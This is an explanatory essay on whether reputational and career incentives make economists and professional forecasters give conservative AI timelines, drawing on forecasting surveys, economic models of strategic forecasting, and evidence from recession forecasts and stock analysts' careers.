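# Do incentives push economists and professional forecasters toward conservative AI forecasts?

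## The gap in AI forecasts and the claim that incentives explain it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability or have a given effect on the world. The best timelines are probability distributions (a 10% chance by one year, a 50% chance by another), but people usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Much of the argument concerns two milestones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because AGI is defined by capability and transformative AI by economic effect, a person can consistently expect AGI soon and an economic transformation much later, or never.

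Economists and professional forecasters tend to expect slower and milder effects from AI than the people who build it or study its dangers. One explanation is that their professions punish boldness, so an economist risks more by making a radical forecast than by predicting that things will go on much as before. A radical forecast here means a forecast of a large break from past trends, such as AGI within a few years or growth at several times the historical rate.

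### How far apart the forecasts are

The broadest current figures come from a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, together with a group of superforecasters: people recruited for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026. The bar for AGI was high. The system must be commercially available. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post words the bar differently, as beating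 top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, and 2047. These dates assume that the event happens this century. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80%, and treating the medians as one person's answers, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, not reaching 50% until the late 2050s.

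The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI milestones much sooner. It usually forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was mid-2028. In August, his co-author Brendan Halstead's forecast was more spread out, with a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

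The 2028 and 2050 dates are for different milestones, so the gap between the forecasts can't be read as simply 22 years. An automated coder only has to replace the software engineers at one firm. The panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at a capped price and on the open market, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does. Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, whereas the panel's question carried no such condition. Someone could hold both forecasts at once, though there would be some tension between them.

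Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison possible on 10 November 2026 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is in one respect harder than the panel's AGI, because it requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. But it doesn't include the panel's requirements for a price cap, a commercial release and a vote. These differences in definition can hardly explain the whole gap between roughly even odds before 2028 and the panel's one-in-five chance by 2039.

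Timing may explain some of the gap. The November forecasters moved their dates mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The panel had answered half a year earlier. Its later rounds covered major risks and then, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, benefits such as longer lives. The spring answers therefore seem to be the panel's latest on AGI.

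Other forecasts from the same month also differ. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomed the move toward shorter timelines but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that it handles far shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. People who follow the field closely dispute the early dates, so those dates are not a known truth from which economists depart.

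Wording alone can also move a date by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the question of when every occupation would be automatable, the date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. This 56-year gap is much larger than the three-year gap between the panel's experts and its superforecasters, and incentives are unlikely to have caused it, since the respondents came from one profession and answered one survey.

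The range of forecasts widens further when the question is about economic effects. In a conversation published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation, two of its researchers compared their median forecasts for when growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years. Matthew Barnett said 10 to 15 years and Ege Erdil about 35. Barnett was also only 70–80% sure that a cheap system as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30%, so he expected such growth later than the capability itself. Erdil gave a later date because he saw mathematics, where AI had improved fastest, as one input into a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, and because AI had improved much more slowly at carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change. He conceded that he had underestimated both AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue, and had shortened his timelines.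 They were still unusually long compared with his colleagues', so fear of looking too bold is a poor explanation of his view.

The panel also doesn't fit the simplest version of the incentive story. Its superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than its experts did. They also expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The expert median of 2050 pools economists with AI scientists and policy people, so it can't be read as the economists' forecast. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which describes a survey by Ezra Karger and others, separates the groups and finds them close on the pace of AI itself. The widest gap in these figures is between a broad panel and a few specialists and company insiders, and any explanation based on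 the economics profession in particular has to account for that.

### What the incentive claim says

The claim is that a failed radical forecast harms an economist or professional forecaster more than an equally mistaken cautious forecast does, and that this unequal penalty pushes forecasts in those professions toward caution. Suppose one economist predicts that growth will reach 15% a year by 2035, and it stays at 2%. Another predicts 2%, and it reaches 15%. Both are wrong by thirteen percentage points. If the claim is right, the bold economist looks like a crank, while the cautious one's reputation suffers little because nearly everybody else made the same mistake. The penalty could be real and still move forecasts by too little to matter, so supporting the claim requires evidence both that the penalty exists and that it has a meaningful effect on forecasts.

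A penalty of this kind could affect forecasts in several ways. The most obvious is shading, where forecasters report something other than what they believe because of how others will receive it. For example, an economist who privately expects AGI around 2035 might tell a journalist 2050, or publish a projection in which AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to growth.

Selection affects who becomes or stays a forecaster, so it can make a profession's forecasts more conservative even if everyone reports their views honestly. Suppose thirty of a hundred doctoral students in economics expect transformative AI within fifteen years. If twenty of the thirty leave and everyone else stays, the share who expect it falls from 30% to 12.5%, or ten of the remaining eighty. Whether this supports the claim depends on why the twenty left. If they left because journals kept rejecting their papers, it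 does. If they left because AI companies offered them better jobs, the profession would look just as cautious, but no one would have been punished for their views.

The remaining possibility is that incentives shape beliefs, so that people come to believe what is safe to say. An economist who doubts that he could publish on very fast AI progress has little reason to spend a year working through the arguments for it. He hears them mainly from outsiders, perhaps in unfamiliar vocabulary, and may hold them to a stricter standard than the usual growth models, so he ends up sincerely sceptical. An observer would find it very hard to distinguish this from scepticism based on the merits of the arguments, or from a habit of thought, absorbed in training, that reflects a century of fairly steady growth. Such a habit may be mistaken, but it is not a response to a penalty.

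Of these routes, only shading predicts a gap between private and public views, because only shading changes what people report without changing what they believe. If forecasters are shading, the same people should give earlier dates when asked in confidence with nothing at stake. Selection predicts no such gap because people with bolder views are no longer in the profession or never joined it. Belief formation predicts none because the private view has itself shifted. An anonymous poll in which economists repeat their published views would therefore count against shading, but not against selection or belief formation. To detect selection, a researcher would have to find the people who left or never entered. To detect belief formation, she would have to follow the same people as they join or leave a profession, or track their views when the rewards change.

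Incentives are also said to favour early dates. Company leaders raise money on the prospect of powerful AI soon, and organisations that work on its dangers can make a stronger case to funders if the danger is close. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* attributes the AI experts' greater optimism about growth in the survey by Karger and others partly to "talking your own book". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that many readers of his March 2025 essay on the chance of AGI by 2030 accused him of buying into the hype of AI chief executives. The same mechanisms could operate here. Executives can give investors earlier dates than they themselves expect, people who think AGI is remote have less reason to take a job building it, and people who spend years among colleagues with short timelines may well shorten their own.

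### What a motive can show about a forecast

Proving either charge would not settle when AGI will arrive. It is the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how people came to hold it. An economist may gain from predicting slow change and still be right, and so may a chief executive who profits from predicting an early date. Economists also have substantive reasons for caution, which can be assessed without asking who benefits from them. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute cited slow and uneven adoption and bottlenecks in energy, chips and construction.

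A forecaster's motives do matter for testimony, the part of a forecast that a listener accepts because of who is speaking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a frank forecaster is asked whether AGI will arrive by 2040. She says no in 90% of the cases where it won't and in 10% of the cases where it will. A listener who starts at even odds and hears "no" should become 90% confident that it won't. Now suppose a penalty for failed radical forecasts leads her to say no in 98% of the cases where it won't arrive and in 60% of the cases where it will. Her "no" should then make the listener only 62% confident that it won't. This is much weaker evidence, but it still counts against AGI by 2040, and a listener who ignored it would stay at 50%. Her "yes" becomes stronger evidence, because she now says it less often when it is false. It should make the listener 95% confident that AGI will arrive by 2040,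 up from 90% without the penalty.

When Todd revisited his essay after a year and a half, he concluded that its forecasts of AI capabilities at the end of 2026 had been too slow. He was assessing his own work, and a stricter reviewer might disagree. But even if his readers were right to suspect his motives, they could not have known from that alone whether his forecasts were too fast or too slow.

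## How rewards and penalties bend a forecast

An incentive can make a forecaster more cautious or bolder, depending on how the forecaster's audience treats different kinds of mistakes. Economists have worked out the effects of several kinds of reward, some of which encourage caution and others boldness. The same person can face both.

### Unequal costs for early and late dates

Suppose a forecaster has to name a single year for the arrival of AGI. She faces a penalty of a for each year her date is too early and b for each year it is too late. The penalty could be lost money, embarrassment or lost invitations, and only the ratio of a to b affects which year minimizes her expected penalty. She privately gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2029, a 50% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2050.

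To find her best report, take any date she might name and ask whether she would gain by moving it a year later. Let F be the probability she gives to AGI arriving by that date. With probability 1 − F, AGI won't have arrived by then, so the date is too early and moving it back saves her a. With probability F, AGI will already have arrived, so the date is too late and moving it back costs her another b. (AGI might also arrive during the extra year itself, but this complication disappears if she moves the date by days instead of years.) She gains from the move as long as a(1 − F) is larger than bF, and should stop where the two are equal:

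F = a/(a + b)

If both mistakes are penalized equally, F is one half and she reports her median, 2036. If forecasting too early is penalized four times as heavily as forecasting too late, F is 4/5 and she reports 2050. If forecasting too late is penalized four times as heavily, F is 1/5 and she reports 2029. The same person with the same beliefs could therefore sound like a sceptic in an economics department and an enthusiast at an AI company. People who say economists are too timid and people who say AI companies hype their dates are applying the same formula with different penalties.

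The penalty on early dates moved her report 14 years, while the penalty on late dates moved it only seven, because her uncertainty extends further after 2036 than before it. Milder penalties also have unequal effects. If her probability rises evenly between the dates above, a 2:1 penalty on early dates gives a report of about 2044, and the reverse gives about 2032. A forecaster who was surer of the date, with a 20% chance by 2034 and an 80% chance by 2038, would move only two years from 2036 even under a 4:1 penalty. Penalties can therefore shift AGI timelines, which are usually very wide, more than forecasts of next year's inflation. If the first forecaster gave AGI less than an 80% chance of ever arriving, her best answer under a 4:1 penalty on early dates would be "never", because no date would be late enough.

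A listener who knew the ratio could work out that 2050 was her 80% date, but not that her median was 2036, because beliefs with different medians can have the same 80% date.

The formula takes the two penalties as given, so anyone who claims that economists face a 4:1 ratio between them still has to explain where that ratio comes from. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) suggests that it can come from forecasters' wish for a good reputation and their wish to beat other forecasters.

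### The wish to look well informed

A forecaster whose clients want accurate forecasts can still build a better reputation by reporting something other than her best estimate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that this is true even when nobody has a stake in what the forecast leads people to do.

In the model, the forecaster and her audience start from the same expectation, called the prior, which is based on what everyone knows. She then receives some private evidence, called a signal. Better forecasters tend to get signals closer to the truth, but neither she nor the audience knows how good she is. The audience later judges her ability by comparing her forecast with what happened, and her pay and career depend on that judgment.

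Suppose the prior is that the economy will grow by 2%, and a forecaster's private evidence, taken alone, points to 10%. Because her evidence is noisy, she gives it a weight of 0.25 and the prior a weight of 0.75. Her honest forecast is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

An audience that knows these weights and assumes she is honest will infer from a 4% forecast that her evidence pointed to 10%. It will then judge her evidence by comparing 10% with actual growth. She expects growth of about 4%, so she expects her evidence to look about six points off. She would rather the audience believe that her evidence pointed to 4%, her best guess at the outcome. Someone with that evidence would honestly forecast 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5%, so she reports 2.5%. This gives her actual evidence a weight of one sixteenth instead of one quarter.

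A forecaster who wants to look well informed shades her forecast toward what her audience already expects, which need not be the cautious answer. Among economists who expect 2% growth, she would lower her forecast if her evidence pointed to an AI boom and raise it if her evidence pointed to a slump. In an office where everybody expects AGI by 2028, a doubter would give an earlier date than she believes.

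A more sophisticated audience would see through this. If it knew that a report of 2.5% came from evidence of 10%, it would again judge her against 10%, and she would have to shade further, and so on without end. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no way of reporting can last if it lets the audience work out her exact evidence. A vaguer kind of report can last, in which she credibly conveys whether her evidence lies above or below 2% but not how far. Trying to look like a good forecaster therefore makes her forecasts less precise than honest ones, though not biased on average.

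The lost precision matters most for radical forecasts. Suppose growth follows a bell curve around 2% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An audience that learns only that a forecaster's evidence was above 2% should expect growth of about 2.8%. It should expect the same whether her evidence was exceptional or pointed only to 3%, in which case her honest forecast would be 2.25%. The 2.8% figure is right on average across all the forecasters who say "above", but the audience can't tell which of them had exceptional evidence. A profession could therefore pass a test for bias without conveying its members' most surprising information.

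Forecasters have less reason to shade their forecasts when the audience will eventually see the outcome. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if the audience never saw it, a forecaster who cared only about her reputation would repeat the prior. A forecast of next year's growth can be checked fairly soon, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2050 may retire before then, and in the meantime her colleagues can judge her only by how sensible the forecast sounds. On this reasoning, the pressure to conform should be stronger for long-range AI forecasts than for the forecasts economists usually make.

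In a companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) proved that when evidence can vary continuously, experts will not be fully honest except in a few specially balanced cases. In their main examples, experts lean toward what the audience expects because they fear that people will attribute an extreme prediction to noise. But able forecasters have better evidence and so more reason to depart from the prior, which means that bold views can be a sign of ability. A forecaster who knows how able she is may therefore want to exaggerate if the audience takes her report as her honest best estimate. So the theory gives no general reason to expect caution from economists who are confident in their own judgment.

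### Why it is safer to be wrong together

A forecaster also has to think about how she will look next to her colleagues. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied managers who ignore good information of their own and copy other managers' investments. This can be rational for a manager who worries about her reputation in the labour market.

Their model has two managers who decide one after the other. Able managers tend to see the same evidence because they are picking up on something real, while less able managers see only noise. So when the two disagree, it is more likely that at least one of them isn't able.

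Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and the others are each in effect tossing a coin. Anna forecasts first, and Ben has contrary evidence. If the audience assumes that both report what their own evidence shows, Ben will look more able by agreeing with Anna, whether she is right or wrong. If she is right, the audience raises its probability that he is able from 50% to 64% if he agreed with her, and lowers it to 20% if he contradicted her. If she is wrong, the probability is 53% if he agreed, but only 47% if he contradicted her, because two able forecasters would have agreed.

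Once people expect Ben to copy, they learn nothing from his agreement and his figure stays at 50%. He still has no reason to disagree, since that would leave him at 47% at best. This may be why an economist who predicted 2% growth along with everyone else would keep most of her reputation after an AI boom. Economists learn similar models and read the same data, so their colleagues could plausibly blame a shared error on bad luck.

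Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able people's errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in general it doesn't. Even if Anna's and Ben's evidence is independent, Ben learns something from her forecast. If the prior favoured her side, he may conclude that she is probably right and his own evidence is misleading. Agreeing with her is then also his best chance of looking able. In a long enough line of forecasters, someone will start copying, whatever the prior was.

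It is hard to infer forecasters' motives from their agreement, because a forecaster who cared only about accuracy might also set aside her own evidence after seeing many colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. If fifty economists publish similar estimates of AI's effect on growth, another who publishes a similar estimate may be protecting her reputation, or she may think that her fifty colleagues know more than she does.

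### Testing reputation in a laboratory

Researchers rarely know what a real forecaster privately believed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they supplied the private information themselves. Each of the 94 participants in the main sessions played either a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds.

A reporter privately saw the colour of a ball's shell and then predicted whether its hidden core was blue or orange. The ball was equally likely to have come from an informative urn, where the shell always matched the core, or an uninformative one, where the shell's colour gave no clue to the core. Neither the reporter nor the evaluator knew which urn it was. After seeing the prediction and the core, the evaluator estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned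 more when this estimate was higher, and so was paid for seeming well informed, while the evaluator was paid for judging accurately.

In some rounds 60% of the balls had blue cores, and in others 80% did. Before seeing the shell, the reporter chose either to announce its true colour or to announce blue no matter what, so nobody could announce orange after seeing a blue shell.

In theory, a reporter's best choice differs between the two kinds of round. In the 60% rounds, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with a probability of 67%, and she does best to report honestly if the evaluator trusts her. In the 80% rounds, the core is still more likely to be blue, with a probability of 57%, and she does better to announce blue whatever the evaluator believes. The dividing line is a 75% chance of blue before she sees the shell, which is also how often the shell matches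 the core across the two urns. Roughly, a reporter should announce evidence for the unlikely outcome only if the reliability of her evidence exceeds the probability that the consensus assigns to the likely one.

After practice, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% of the time in the 80% rounds. As the theory predicted, they hid their evidence more often when it went against a stronger consensus. But they also hid it about half the time in the 60% rounds, where honesty paid slightly better given how the evaluators behaved. About 30% of reporters were more honest than the theory predicted. They mostly told the truth in both kinds of round, although this cost them money in the 80% rounds, and Meloso and colleagues suggest that they disliked lying. Another 41% mostly hid orange shells in both, and only 15% switched between honesty and hiding as the theory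 predicted.

The evaluators' average estimates show how much each kind of mistake cost:

| Announcement and core | Estimate in theory | Average in 60% rounds | Average in 80% rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, and correct | 50–67% | 54% | 56% |
| Blue, but wrong | 0–50% | 35% | 30% |
| Orange, and correct | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Orange, but wrong | 0% | 15% | 17% |

Evaluators began each round with even odds that the urn was informative. A wrong orange announcement lowered that estimate by about 34 points, and a wrong blue one by 15 to 20. A failed forecast of the unlikely outcome therefore did roughly twice as much damage as a failed forecast of the likely one, while correctly forecasting the unlikely outcome earned hardly any extra credit. This resembles the unequal penalty that economists are said to face, but the rules of the game partly created it. Reporters could announce orange only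 if they had an orange shell, so a wrong orange announcement proved that the urn was uninformative, whereas a wrong blue one might have come from a well-informed reporter who had hidden an orange shell.

Contrary to the theory, evaluators gave more weight in the 80% rounds to whether a blue announcement was correct. They should have given it less, because reporters hid more in those rounds. After a wrong blue announcement, evaluators' average estimate was 30%, but reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. This is consistent with mistaking accuracy for honesty, and it made hiding less profitable than it would have been if evaluators had understood the reporters. If real audiences react in the same way, economists who go along with a mistaken consensus may be penalised more than the theory implies.

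Meloso and colleagues ran further sessions with computers as evaluators. When the computers treated every announcement as truthful, reporters chose the honest plan about 66% of the time in the 60% rounds, where the consensus was weak. This was more often than with human evaluators, but there was no such increase in the 80% rounds. When the computers instead started with uncertainty about the announcements and updated from experience, reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators.

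The experiment is good evidence that people will hide information to look well informed, even when only another person's opinion of them and a modest payment are at stake. We can't infer from it how far an economist would shade an AI forecast, because the reporters could only hide or reveal their evidence, had no rivals, and were judged every round.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

Some forecasters care more about being the one who got it right than about being thought reliable. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, ranks the economists in its forecasting survey, and the winner gets far more press attention than the runner-up. In 1997 the economist Dean Croushore suggested that some survey participants might move toward the consensus to avoid bad publicity, while others might make bold forecasts to stand out.

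Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest among a very large number of forecasters, in which those who forecast the outcome correctly share the prize. Each forecaster therefore wants to be right when few others are. The forecaster from the growth example, whose honest estimate is 4%, is most likely to be right if she says 4%. But probability changes slowly near the peak of a bell curve, so a forecast slightly away from 4% is almost as likely to be right. Her rivals all put weight on the same 2% prior, so the number of rival forecasts falls quickly at higher growth rates.

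In the example above, if all her rivals reported honestly, the forecaster would be about 15% less likely to hit the outcome by moving from 4% to 5%, but she would have about 85% fewer people to share the prize with. Her rivals can make the same calculation, and as they exaggerate too, the forecasts spread out and there is less to gain from going further. Every forecaster ends up giving her own evidence a weight of about 0.43 instead of 0.25, so the one in the example announces 5.5%.

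Forecasters in a contest exaggerate in whichever direction their evidence points. A forecaster whose evidence pointed to a slump would predict a deeper one than she expected. In a field that rewards the best single forecast, both AI enthusiasts and AI sceptics would publish more extreme numbers than they believe.

Exaggeration also harms the information in a forecast less than the wish to look well informed does. A listener who understands the contest can work back from her forecast of 5.5% to her evidence of 10%, and then to her honest estimate of 4%. A listener who doesn't will believe the 5.5% and be 1.5 points too high. Believing the shaded forecast of 2.5% would have left him about as far too low.

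Most forecasters presumably care about both reputation and winning. When Marinovic and colleagues combined the two motives in one model, they found that forecasts were honest only if the motives exactly cancelled out. Forecasters move toward the prior when reputation has more weight, and away from it when winning does. In the growth example, if reputation counted for only about 1.8 times as much as at the balancing point, the forecast would shrink to 2%, whatever the forecaster's evidence. An economist with a good name to protect could easily move toward the prior while a newsletter writer who needs attention moves away from it.

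### When honest forecasts look cautious

A forecast can also look conservative when no incentive is at work. Suppose an economist gives a 70% chance to growth of 2.5%, a 20% chance to 4% and a 10% chance to 15%. Her median is 2.5%, which is close to business as usual, but her mean is 0.7 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.05%. She could honestly report either number as her forecast. Someone who compares her median with another person's mean may therefore see a disagreement where there is none.

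The median can also hide a large change in a forecast. If she raised her probability of 15% growth from 10% to 25%, and lowered her probability of 2.5% growth to match, her mean would rise to about 5.9% but her median would stay at 2.5%. A survey that published only medians would miss this change. Proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting the probabilities they believe, avoid this problem because they score the whole distribution.

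Honest forecasters also tend to miss booms and slumps. Anyone with noisy evidence should stay fairly close to the prior, so their forecasts will vary less than the outcomes do. In the growth example, outcomes have a standard deviation of two points and honest forecasts only one. In a year when growth reached 6%, honest forecasts would average 3%. In an earlier version of *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) warned that naive observers could mistake this pattern for herding. Their example was the International Monetary Fund, which had complained that forecasters were too optimistic going into recessions and too pessimistic in expansions. Forecasters who made the best possible use of weak evidence would make the same errors. So if AI brings a boom that most economists failed to predict, this alone won't show that they had been holding back.

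Comparing forecasts with their errors is a more telling test. If an honest forecaster predicts 4% growth many times, growth in those cases should average 4%. If forecasters shade toward the prior for an audience that believes them, their high forecasts will on average turn out too low and their low ones too high. If they exaggerate to win a contest, the opposite will happen. Nobody can yet run this test on AGI forecasts, but economists have published decades of growth and inflation forecasts that can be tested.

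## What the record of economic forecasters shows

Economists' growth forecasts usually miss sudden breaks. A penalty on bold forecasts would produce this pattern, but so would ignorance. Several tests of individual forecasters have also found that they exaggerate rather than hold back.

### Recessions that the consensus missed

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They used the monthly averages that Consensus Economics compiles from private forecasters, and counted a year as a recession if output fell. Their sample had 153 recession years and 1,153 other years.

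| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

April consensus forecasts of no recession the following year provided almost no information about whether one would occur. A recession followed 11.4% of these forecasts, and 11.7% of all years in the sample were recession years.

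The International Monetary Fund did no better than the private forecasters. By April of the year before each downturn, it had foreseen six of the 153, and its errors closely tracked theirs. Its record looks worse in a wider sample compiled by an economist named Brigden, which included countries as small as Nauru (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). By the spring of the year in which a downturn occurred, the fund had projected fewer than a quarter of the downturns in that sample, compared with just over half of those in the 63 countries.

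An and colleagues offer three explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Forecasters may lack the information, because data arrive late, models can't generate large swings, or recessions follow unforeseen events such as political crises. They may update too slowly, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987, writing that people break good and bad news to themselves gradually. Or they may lose more from a false alarm than they gain from a correct warning.

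Between April and October of the year before a recession, forecasters cut their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. Unforeseen financial crises don't seem to be the main problem, since the results hardly changed when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis.

Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues found that when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average, the average forecast was still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of that year. They take this as some evidence that forecasters' errors come from a lack of information rather than a lack of incentives. The finding does count against the explanation that forecasters are penalized only for false recession alarms. But a penalty for straying far from the consensus in either direction would make them miss both booms and recessions,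 and that is closer to the penalty economists are said to face over AI.

The false alarms give a rough test of how strong a penalty could have been. If forecasters were penalized four times as heavily for a false alarm as for a missed recession, they should have predicted a recession only when they thought it at least 80% likely, and at least four in five of their predictions should have come true. Only five of the 13 predictions made in April of the year before came true, and 14 of the 32 made that October. These numbers are imprecise because they are averages across forecasters and recessions come in clusters. Still, unless forecasters were badly overconfident, a penalty that large would have led them to raise fewer false alarms.

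To test for slow updating, An and colleagues checked whether one revision predicted the next. It shouldn't, because a forecaster who expects to cut her forecast again should make the whole cut now. In the private forecasts, a one-point revision between October and April predicted a further 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. This pattern was not statistically detectable in recession years. Forecasters therefore appear to update slowly as a habit, but largely stop doing so once a recession is under way.

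Some of the sluggishness comes from averaging. Marinovic and colleagues show that even when every forecaster is honest, the average forecast gives too much weight to what everyone already believed. In the earlier growth example, the prior was 2% and each forecaster gave her own evidence a weight of 0.25. If 50 such forecasters have independent evidence that averages 10%, their forecasts average 4%. Someone with all 50 pieces of evidence would forecast about 9.5%, because most of the noise would cancel out. A consensus can therefore badly understate a break from trend even when its members forecast honestly and together have enough evidence to detect it.

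### What boldness does to an analyst's career

The penalty itself is easier to measure among stock analysts, because researchers can follow their jobs as well as their forecasts. They publish forecasts of companies' earnings for brokerage houses, and investors can soon check whether those forecasts were right.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus, even after the study controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts made less bold forecasts than experienced ones, seemingly in response to these risks.

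This is about as close as the field evidence comes to the penalty that economists are said to face. One obvious weakness is that researchers find it hard to track analysts who leave the profession, so some of the "terminated" analysts may have gone on to something better.

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied how analysts moved up and down a hierarchy of brokerage houses, which ranged from small regional firms to firms such as Goldman Sachs. Their data covered roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down.

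Hong and Kubik also found that, after controlling for accuracy, analysts whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. This is probably because optimistic forecasts help brokerage houses make money from trading commissions and from bringing companies to market. Accuracy mattered less for analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer had underwritten, and for all analysts during the stock mania of 1996 to 2000.

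Analysts who departed from the consensus in a direction that helped their employer's business did better than those who stayed close to it. An economist at a firm that sells AI investments could be in a similar position, and nothing in the career evidence suggests that her employer would punish her for forecasting too much growth.

### Forecasters who gain by standing out

Competition for publicity can lead some forecasters to make bold predictions and appear to disagree with the rest, even when they all hold the same view. Marinovic and colleagues describe a contest modelled by Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in which all the forecasters have the same information. If everyone thinks a boom has a 10% chance, about a tenth of them will predict one. If fewer did, each would expect a larger share of the attention after a boom, so others would switch to predicting one.

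Marinovic and colleagues looked for exaggeration in 1,318 forecasts of annual growth for 1972 to 2004, which *Business Week* collected from economists at the end of each preceding year. When growth was a point higher than usual, forecasts were about 0.27 points higher. In the researchers' model, this means that forecasters gave their own evidence a weight of 0.27. The researchers then used the disagreement among forecasters to estimate how noisy that evidence was. The noise had about 6.5 times the variance of growth, so an honest forecaster should have given her evidence a weight of 1/(1 + 6.5), or 0.13.

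The forecasters were thus giving their own evidence twice the weight it deserved. By the same estimates, when a forecaster predicted growth a point above the usual forecast, growth turned out only about half a point above its average. A contest would produce this pattern, which is the opposite of shading toward the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues estimated a weight on reputation so small that they couldn't rule out zero.

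The apparent exaggeration could instead be sincere disagreement, because the model assumes that forecasters start from the same prior, and some economists may have different theories of how the economy works. It could also be overconfidence. The forecasts averaged 2.7%, about half a percentage point below actual growth of 3.2%, though the growth figures include later revisions that the forecasters couldn't have known about. Wanting to look well informed or to win a contest doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low on average. So the survey shows some pessimism about growth but no sign that individual forecasters were afraid to differ from one another.

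Research on stock analysts is mixed. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), whose work Marinovic and colleagues summarise, compared analysts' forecasts with their errors and found that analysts overshot, with above-consensus forecasts turning out too high more often than too low. Chen and Jiang (2006), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, reached the same conclusion with two other methods. They found more overshooting when the forecast was more favourable than the consensus, which fits Hong and Kubik's finding that analysts are rewarded for optimism.

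On the other side, Fordham University's *John Shon investigates herding by sell-side analysts in forecasting earnings* reports Shon's estimate that more than 60% of analysts herd. He measured each analyst separately rather than the profession as a whole, so the results needn't conflict. If six in ten analysts stay slightly too close to the consensus and the other four exaggerate a great deal, analysts still exaggerate on average.

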